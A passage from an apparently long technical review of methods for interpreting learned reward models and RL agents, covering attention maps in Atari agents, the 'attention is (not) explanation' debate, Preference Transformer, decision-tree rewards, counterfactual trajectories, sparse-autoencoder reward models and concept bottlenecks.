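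In another test, Mott and colleagues pasted an extra fish into the Seaquest picture at an unexpected time and place. The agent gave the fish a high weight, moved towards it and fired. The fish existed only in the picture, so the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. Mott and colleagues wanted to show that what the agent attends to directly influences its actions. The test shows that the agent reacts to the fish, but an agent without attention might have done the same. To show that the weight mattered, they could have set the weight on the fish to zero and checked whether the agent ignored it.

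An empty region can also have a high weight, so the weights can reveal something that the T-REX patches can't. In Breakout, the map narrowed to a point on the ball's path, and the agent moved towards the ball when the ball reached that point. In Space Invaders, bright spots on both sides of the player's ship seemed to act as tripwires for incoming shots. The tripwire explanation is an interpretation of the maps and the agent's behaviour, and Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps don't necessarily explain a decision fully.

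They also compared the weights with blur maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues. In a Ms Pacman example, the two agreed well, with one head matching the blur map for the policy and another matching the map for the value estimate. The weights alone don't show which output each head affects.

### Free-Lunch Saliency

In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues added a small attention module to a standard Atari network to try to get a saliency map without lowering the agent's score. The module multiplies each region's content by a weight. The weights come from the SoftPlus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, instead of a softmax, so they are positive but don't have to add up to 1.

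The Sparse version then passes all the weighted regions to the next layer without averaging them. This makes its map harder to interpret, because the next layer has separate parameters for each location. A region with an attention weight of 0.1 can count as much as one with a weight of 1 if the next layer multiplies it by 10. The Dense version uses smaller regions, which give a sharper map, and adds up the weighted regions to save memory.

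The researchers trained five agents per game for each version. They also compared the maps with human gaze from Atari-HEAD, which contains 44 hours of play recorded with an eye tracker. One of their measures, shuffled AUC, tests whether a map is brighter where the player looked on that frame than where players looked on other frames of the game. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Game | Score, no attention | Score, Sparse | Score, Dense | Gaze match, Sparse | Gaze match, Dense |
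|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 | No data | No data |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 | 0.530 | 0.698 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 | 0.530 | 0.579 |
| Ms Pacman | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 | 0.520 | 0.610 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 | 0.453 | 0.693 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 | 0.656 | 0.419 |

The Sparse agents played about as well as the standard ones or better, although their Space Invaders score had a standard deviation of 13,230, larger than its average. The Dense agents did worse in five of the six games, so only the Sparse agents' blurrier maps came without lower scores. Part of the drop in performance comes from adding up the regions, which discards their positions, because the Sparse agents also did worse with this step added. Mott and colleagues had restored the positions, but Nikulin and colleagues did not try this.

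Their two kinds of map also suggest different strategies in Breakout. The Dense map focuses on the end of a tunnel as soon as the tunnel is complete, which suggests that the agent plans to shoot through it. The Sparse map stays bright over the upper part of the wall even after the ball has moved away. Nikulin and colleagues speculate that this agent has no concept of a tunnel and strikes wherever it has struck before. That would fit the ToyBox experiments, in which a Breakout agent kept sending the ball to the same places whatever the wall looked like.

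### What agreement with human gaze shows

Two of the ten gaze scores in Nikulin and colleagues' table are below 0.5, and several others are only slightly above it, so the results don't fully support their claim that all their models match human gaze better than random.

The Enduro result depends on the choice of measure. A second measure, normalised scanpath saliency, measures only how bright the map is where the player looked, in standard deviations above the map's average. The Sparse agent scored well on it, at 1.588, but its shuffled AUC was only 0.530. Players probably watch the same stretch of road most of the time, so a map that is always bright there will score well on scanpath saliency without following where they look from moment to moment. The comparison of PPO agents with predicted gaze lacked a control as strict as shuffled AUC.

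Real agreement between a map and human attention would show that the map highlights things a person needs to see. Agreement can also correlate with skill. *A Survey On Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (2024) describes a study in which Atari agents' saliency maps became more similar to expert players' attention as the agents gained experience.

Human gaze shows where the player looks, but the agent may use the same object differently or not at all. A reward model that gives higher reward to long rallies in Pong would match human gaze very well, because players watch the ball. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. People see sharply only near the point they are looking at and rely on peripheral vision for the rest, while a network receives every part of the screen equally sharply. A reward model could therefore have a good reason to respond to something players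 rarely look at, such as the oxygen meter.

### Preference Transformer

The agents above use attention to choose actions. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a reward model, where it weights moments in time instead of regions of a picture. The usual model for learning from comparisons adds up the rewards in each clip, counting every step equally. Kim and colleagues argue that people don't judge this way, because they are sensitive to remarkable moments and earlier events affect how they see later ones.

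Their model takes in the states and actions of a simulated robot over a segment of 100 steps, about three seconds:

1. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, produces a summary $x_t$ for each step $t$. It depends on that step and the ones before it.
2. A final attention layer turns each summary into a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a single number $\hat r_t$, which serves as the predicted reward.
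3. Each step's query gives a set of softmax weights over all $H$ steps in the segment. Averaging these sets gives the importance weight of step $t$:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_t)}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H}\exp(q_i \cdot k_{t'})}$$

4. The segment's total is $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$. The Bradley-Terry formula then compares the totals of two segments as usual.

This design is easier to interpret than those of the game agents. Each value is a single number and no further layers follow, so $w_t \hat r_t$ is exactly what step $t$ adds to the total, including its sign. However, a spike at step $t$ may reflect an earlier event, because $x_t$ also summarises the previous steps.

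Kim and colleagues claim that the weights identify critical events. Their main evidence is a plot of two segments from AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. In the successful segment, the weight spikes when the robot turns right towards the goal. In the failed one, it spikes when the robot flips over. They also provide videos in which brighter borders mark frames with higher weights, and report the same pattern in them.

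This evidence is weak because nobody listed the critical events in advance or counted how often the weight spiked when nothing important was happening. The researchers also supplied the preference labels themselves, following written instructions to mark down robots that had fallen over, so they already knew which events should matter when they looked at the plots. *PrefMMT* (2024) later extended the architecture to treat states and actions separately, and again supported its claims about attention with plots of successful and failed trajectories.

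The agents' scores don't settle the question either, because the reward models compared differ in their kind of network as well as in how they weight steps. With human labels, Preference Transformer agents averaged 49.35 on the AntMaze tasks, compared with 20.16 for agents trained with the usual reward model and 24.29 for agents trained with one that has a memory but weights all steps equally.

An experiment with simulated labels suggests that much of Preference Transformer's advantage comes from something other than learning which moments are critical. A program chose whichever segment had the higher sum of true rewards, counting every step equally, so the labels gave no extra weight to critical moments. Preference Transformer still averaged 50.00 on AntMaze, against 26.31 and 38.97 for the other two models. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to past steps helps the model produce a more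 useful reward.

### The agent never receives the weights

After training the reward model, Kim and colleagues discard the weights and give the agent only $\hat r_t$. If a flip and a small stumble have equal predicted rewards, they therefore count the same for the agent, even if the flip has a large weight and the stumble a tiny one. A plot of $w_t$ helps explain how the model predicts people's preferences, but a plot of $\hat r_t$ is needed to see what the agent will aim for.

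The comparisons also leave some freedom in how the model divides a total between weights and rewards. Take a segment with two steps:

| | Step 1: weight | Step 1: reward | Step 2: weight | Step 2: reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

Both models give the segment a total of 1, so they make the same prediction about it. But model B's weight plot would highlight step 2, where the reward is 0, and an agent trained on model B would get twice as much reward for step 1. Training on many segments narrows the possibilities, but the loss has no separate target for the weights.

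### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers who work on language had already debated how much attention weights explain. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that classify texts, answer questions or compare sentences. Most used an LSTM, which reads the words in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, followed by an attention layer that weights the words.

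The researchers first compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance, its gradient and the change in output after deleting it. For film reviews, the rank correlation of attention with gradients was about 0.37, and with deletion about 0.30. The two other measures generally agreed better with each other than with attention. When the researchers replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspect this is because the LSTM mixes information between words, so the weight on a word also reflects other words.

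Next, they changed the attention weights of trained networks and kept everything else fixed. In one negative review, most of the weight was on the word "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They could also move the weight to the word "was" without noticeably changing the prediction. They argue that a map of the original weights is misleading if a very different map gives the same answer. Changing the weights did change the output in some cases, such as medical notes on patients with diabetes, where the answer depends on a few telling words.

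Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. The network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace picked new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one.

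They proposed four tests of their own:

- Fix all the weights at the same value and retrain. If the network does as well as before, it didn't need attention, and its weights can't explain much.
- Retrain from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Use the learned weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately, and check whether they help it.
- Train an adversary, a complete second network that makes the same predictions as the first with weights as different as possible.

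The table gives results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The last three columns are for the simpler network, using weights from different sources.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights | Simple network: equal weights | Simple network: learned weights | Simple network: adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
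| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews, sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews, full texts | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

Learned weights helped the simpler network on all four datasets, so they aren't arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much less useful on three of the four. On two other datasets, both of news articles, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those datasets from their tests.

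However, Wiegreffe and Pinter did manage to train adversarial models. On the diabetes dataset, one matched the original F1 score of 0.775 with clearly different attention weights, although the difference was less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's experiments. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation.

Jain and Wallace therefore agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter on more than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree mainly about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace want it to be faithful, meaning it identifies the inputs responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to a person, can also be useful.

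The stricter standard seems right for inspecting a reward model, because the purpose is to find faults and a plausible explanation of a faulty reward could hide them. By that standard, the adversaries are a serious problem, and the simpler network's success doesn't remove it. That success shows that the weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but not that the original network relied on those words.

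The objection to changing weights in isolation is still sound, and a recent definition makes it more precise. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of interventions and training covered the altered states they produce. Shuffled weights fail the second condition. So would the black patches in the T-REX maps, since those reward models never trained on patched frames.

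*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why one would use attention to find out which inputs mattered when saliency methods are designed for that purpose. For a reward model, deleting an object and recording the change in reward measures the object's influence more directly than an attention weight does. Attention takes less compute, though, and can suggest which objects to delete.

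Attention weights that agree with other measures of feature importance may still not help people. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied only tasks where attention correlates well with feature importance, and asked whether showing people the attention weights increased their trust in and reliance on a model. They concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation.

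### Testing the weights of a reward model

Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests would suit Preference Transformer well, but Kim and colleagues report none of them. The easiest is to retrain the model with every attention weight fixed at $1/H$. If it predicts people's preferences equally well, the spikes in the plots explain little. Comparing random starting points would also take little extra computation, since Kim and colleagues already trained each reward model from eight. If the weight spikes at a flip in only some of the models, a spike isn't a reliable sign of what people care about.

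In a third test, the researcher would compare recordings of the same run with and without the flip to see whether $w_t$ and $\hat r_t$ change at that moment, and whether the predicted preference changes with them. The effect on $\hat r_t$ matters most because the agent trains on it.

Errors in attention weights matter more when a method uses the weights to set the reward. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) trains a separate network to predict the next state and uses that network's attention weights as estimates of each state's importance when updating the reward model. But a state can be useful for predicting what happens next without affecting which clip a person prefers.

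*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a similar method for language models. It divides the reward model's overall score for a written answer among the answer's words or word fragments, according to the attention weights in the model's last layer. A fragment with a large weight gets a large share, even if it contributed as little as the score display did in the toy example. Replacing a few of the highest-weighted fragments and scoring the answer again would show how often this happens.

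## Explanations that name features or show behaviour

A heat map shows where on the screen a reward model responds. To judge the reward, a person also needs to know which feature matters there, whether it raises or lowers the reward, and what an agent would do to get more reward. Some newer methods name the features, some build the reward model from readable steps, and some show pairs of behaviours with their rewards. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on small simulated worlds and language models, not on Atari games.

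### Letting a demonstrator check named features

The smallest change is to apply attribution to inputs whose meaning people already know. In *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) use the example of a car that learns from recordings of a driver who always stops for a person walking two dogs. The recordings never show dogs without a person, so they fit a reward for stopping for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object.

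Their method, REVEALE, lets the demonstrator look for the mistake:

1. The demonstrator picks a situation, and the system shows its predicted reward there with a number for each named feature, such as "human" or "dog".
2. The demonstrator accepts or rejects this explanation.
3. After a rejection, the system shows explanations from other reward functions that fit the recordings, and the demonstrator picks the better of two.
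4. The system updates its reward to fit the answers and repeats the check.

The demonstrator can tell from a low number for "dog" in the ordinary scene that the car may not stop for a dog alone, without having to think of that case in advance.

The paper also shows how much information is lost when an explanation omits the sign. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, its gradient with respect to the features is $w$, and a saliency map of absolute values is $|w|$. A demonstrator who could state the correct gradient would determine the reward completely, while stating only the correct absolute values would leave up to $2^d$ combinations of signs, or 16 for four features. Choosing between two gradient explanations is easier than stating the gradient, and each choice rules out about half of the remaining reward functions on average, so seven choices would rule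 out about 99%.

The experiments in five small simulated worlds are consistent with this. In a world with lava and in the dog example, absolute-value maps showed the right feature but not whether it should count for or against the agent. They did about as well as the other methods when the only question was which feature mattered. Signed gradients predicted preferences best in four of the five worlds. T-REX stopped improving after 1,024 ranked recordings because the additional ones contained nothing about the new situations.

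Mahmud and colleagues mention no human participants, and a real demonstrator might not know which attributions are correct. The method also needs a list of features that includes the one causing the fault. An Atari reward model receives pixels, so someone would have to convert the screen into objects before using the method.

### Rewards built as decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of questions and gives a reward at the end, so a short tree can show both the feature and its direction. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, trained such trees on preferences. An ordinary tree sends each input either left or right, which backpropagation can't train. Theirs sends it left with probability

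$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big)$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the learned parameters of branching point $i$, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\beta$ sets how sharp the decision is. The predicted reward is the average over all end points, or leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each. Training uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as T-REX.

Suppose a tree has four leaves with probabilities 0.72, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05 and rewards 1, 0, 0.5 and 0. The weighted reward is 0.745, and a reader would have to follow all four paths to explain it. Kalra and Brown therefore also tried using only the most likely leaf, which here gives a reward of 1 and leaves a single path to follow.

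The first experiment used CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole without tipping it past 12 degrees or going more than 2.4 units from the centre. The training data came from random play, in which the pole usually fell long before the cart left its range. The resulting tree split mostly on the pole's angle and had no clear boundary for the cart's position. The table gives the average true return of agents trained on each reward, out of a maximum of 200.

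| Cart's starting position | Tree, weighted | Tree, single leaf | Ordinary network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| At the edge of the range | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment", because agents starting near the centre gave no sign of it. Reading the tree would have revealed the missing rule before anyone trained an agent. Their claim that the ordinary network offered no such warning seems too strong, because the reward depends on only two numbers here and anyone could have plotted the network's output over the whole range of both.

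Trees were also tested on images, which are harder, using gridworlds where each square showed a handwritten digit and the reward was that digit's value. Agents trained on trees did almost as well as those trained on a neural network. With the digits 0 to 9, they earned 97.3% of the best possible return using the weighted reward and 92.9% using a single leaf, compared with 97.7% for the network. But this tree had 15 branching points, and the researchers found it hard to interpret.

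### What the Atari trees showed

Kalra and Brown then trained trees on the published T-REX preference data for Breakout and Beam Rider. Each branching point needed a convolutional layer, so nobody could read its rule directly. Kalra and Brown instead sorted screens by their probability of going left and compared the screens at the two extremes. A person still has to guess which difference between the screens matters, which is part of the problem with heat maps.

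In Breakout, the tree gave more reward to screens with more bricks missing, and the researchers found no evidence that it recognised the ball hitting a brick. The T-REX map did not show whether bricks raised or lowered the reward. The tree shows the direction of their effect, but only on its own reward. Two of the tree's four leaves were never reached, so in practice it made a single decision. A version retrained with a penalty that encouraged it to use both branches equally also rewarded missing bricks.

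The Beam Rider tree gave a reward of 1 when a shot was about to hit an enemy ship, but 0 once it had hit. The screen flashes both after a hit and when the player loses a life, so the tree may have assigned a low reward to both flashes. This explanation names a feature, the direction of its effect and a likely cause. Removing the flash from a few screens would be a simple test.

The evidence about behaviour is less convincing. Agents trained on the trees moved to one side, stayed alive and never fired. Kalra and Brown attribute this to the faulty reward, but their agents trained on a T-REX reward did the same and averaged only 323.1 points, about a tenth of the original T-REX score. Kalra and Brown trained these agents with A2C instead of PPO, and averaged ten runs instead of reporting the best of three. They didn't report results for A2C agents trained on the true score, so poor policy training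 could explain much of the failure.

The trees also performed worse than the T-REX network. The table shows the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) for the best version of each kind.

| Game | Tree, weighted | Tree, single leaf | T-REX network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 29.3 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

The readable, single-leaf trees reached about a third of the network's score in Breakout and a quarter in Beam Rider. Kalra and Brown suspect that a single leaf gives a reward that is too sparse to learn from. If so, an agent could train on a detailed reward while people inspect a simpler version, as with reward preprocessing.

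### Pairs of behaviours with different rewards

The counterfactual trajectories of Wehner and colleagues show behaviour by pairing a recorded trajectory with an alternative from the same starting point. If a car driving straight gets an average reward of 4 and the same car swerving gets 2, a viewer can guess that the reward discourages swerving. The pair shows which behaviour gets the higher reward, but the viewer has to work out which feature causes the difference, since a swerve also changes the distance to the other lane.

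Many pairs would be useless, so the method scores each one on six criteria:

- Validity is the absolute difference between the two average rewards.
- Proximity is high when the two stretches contain similar positions and actions.
- Diversity favours pairs that differ from those already shown.
- State importance is high when the agent strongly prefers some actions at the starting point.
- Realisticness is the alternative's average reward minus the original's, since a trained agent is more likely to do what earns more.
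- Sparsity favours short stretches.

The score is a weighted sum of these. One search algorithm, MCTO, adapts the tree search used in game-playing programs. From each point in the recording, it tries different actions, completes each alternative with random moves, and favours the branches that score well. A simpler algorithm, DaC, makes the agent depart from its recorded actions three times and then lets its policy continue.

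The test world was a burning building where the agent gets 10 points for each person it rescues and 1 for each step it uses a fire extinguisher. The researchers used AIRL to learn a reward from 1,000 expert recordings. To test whether the pairs were informative, they trained a neural network, as a stand-in for a person, on 800 pairs. The network received 46 handmade features, such as the number of people saved, and had to predict the rewards of new stretches of behaviour and the reward differences within pairs.

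The network learned most from MCTO's pairs, less from DaC's, and far less from random pairs. Even so, the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, which accounts for about 36% of the variation. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the features lost information or that there were too few examples. They also found that the learned reward was noisy and often differed between apparently similar situations.

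This shows that the pairs contain usable information, but not that people could extract it. Nobody is likely to study 800 pairs, and a person wouldn't receive the 46 measurements. The experiment also doesn't test the main idea, that contrast helps, because it doesn't include a second network trained on the same amount of unpaired behaviour.

MCTO's stretches averaged only 2.76 steps, which is short for a method meant to reveal plans that take several steps. Short stretches are also vulnerable to potential shaping. If both last $T$ steps and there is no discounting, shaping changes the difference between their average rewards by

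$$\frac{\Phi(s_{\text{alternative}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{original}})}{T}$$

where the two states are the ones in which the stretches end. The potential of the shared starting state cancels. If the end states differ in potential by 3 and $T = 3$, the viewer sees a difference of 1 that doesn't affect the best policy. Choosing alternatives that return to the original path would remove this, because both stretches would then end in the same state.

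Validity had the strongest relationship with how much the stand-in learned, while sparsity had little or none. People may need different priorities because they can compare only a few features at a time. The study covered one learned reward in one environment, and the method works only in environments that can return to an earlier state.

### Features found inside a language reward model

Researchers can look for features in the internal state of reward models that score written answers. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) computed the reward from such features in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one idea.

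Their model, SARM, takes the internal state halfway through a language model, after the last word of the answer. It converts this state into feature activations $z_i$, sets all but the largest to zero, and adds them up with learned weights:

$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

In the version based on a 3-billion-parameter model, this leaves at most 144 of 49,152 features active. The product $z_i w_i$ is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the reward, including its sign. Later layers cannot compensate for a removed feature here, whereas Nadaf suspects they may do so in ordinary reward models.

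Readable features did not seem to make SARM less accurate. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models judge answers, a SARM model with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model with 7.5 billion. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, then training it on the preferences, lowered the score to 68.4. The two smaller SARM models scored 62.5 and 64.2.

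The feature names are the weak point. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, read texts that activated each feature, described what they had in common and rated how consistent they were. The rating used the same texts as the description, and the paper reports no test on new ones. A better test would be to give someone only the description and ask them to predict which unseen answers activate the feature.

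The published examples suggest that such a test is necessary. A feature labelled as ethical considerations has a positive weight, but one of the texts that activate it is a routine offer to answer further questions. If the feature partly detects polite endings, the model may be rewarding politeness that the label describes as ethics. One sentence about reusable code also appears under two labels, "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

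Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of one safety-related feature. Rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and barely changed for all other answers. The rise follows from the formula, because multiplying $w_i$ by $\alpha$ changes the reward by $(\alpha - 1)w_i z_i$ wherever the feature is active. The experiment is useful because it shows that the feature was mostly inactive on other answers, including the rejected answers to safety questions. But they tested only this feature, which they chose because it was often active on safe answers in another dataset.

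Editing the text would test a label more directly. When He and colleagues tested their descriptions of reward models this way, more than half of the descriptions failed. Zhang and colleagues also didn't train a language model on SARM's reward, so the effect on behaviour remains untested.

### Rewards with the concepts chosen in advance

Another approach is to choose the names first. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, used ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, honesty and safety. Their model predicts a score $c_k$ for each concept, with a measure of uncertainty, and a weight $w_k$ that depends on the question:

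$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k c_k$$

This design is called a concept bottleneck because all the information about the answer has to pass through these ten scores. Verbosity could have a negative weight for a simple question and a positive one for a request for detail.

Labelling every pair of answers on ten concepts is expensive, so the researchers focused on choosing which labels to request. The best strategy requested the labels expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. It improved concept accuracy faster than random selection did, while accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same.

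Unlike SARM's names, these concepts have labels to check the scores against. However, a judge based on GPT-4o produced the labels, so the accuracy measures agreement with that judge, not with people. The overall preferences were also a linear combination of the judge's ten scores. A model that adds up ten weighted concepts should fit such data well, so its success does not show whether human preferences have this form.

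A concept score can also reflect something other than the concept it names. If longer answers usually win, the model could give them higher "correctness" scores and still predict the winner. Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of leakage is a known problem. Changing an answer's length but not its facts would show whether the correctness score depends on length.

### Game rewards as of 2026

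Of these methods, only the decision trees seem to have been applied to reward models for Atari games, and only for two games. Counterfactual trajectories and REVEALE have been used only in small simulated worlds. Saulières also lists rewards written as finite state machines, which are readable because they consist of a few named stages and the transitions between them. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) calculates the importance of named features in a simple taxi game, but for a value estimate used for reward shaping, not for a reward learned from people.

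Nobody seems to have trained a sparse autoencoder or a concept bottleneck on an Atari reward model. Concepts should be easier to label in games than in written answers, because the game's memory stores many of them exactly. For Breakout, a researcher could use ToyBox to record the number of bricks, the position of the ball and whether a brick has just broken, then train a reward model that uses only these. The weights would give a direction for each concept, and editing the game's state would test whether each score measures the concept it is named after.

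A reward limited to named concepts can't reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to name. If an unrestricted network trained on the same clips ranked new clips much better, it would be using something other than those concepts, and a saliency map could help locate it.
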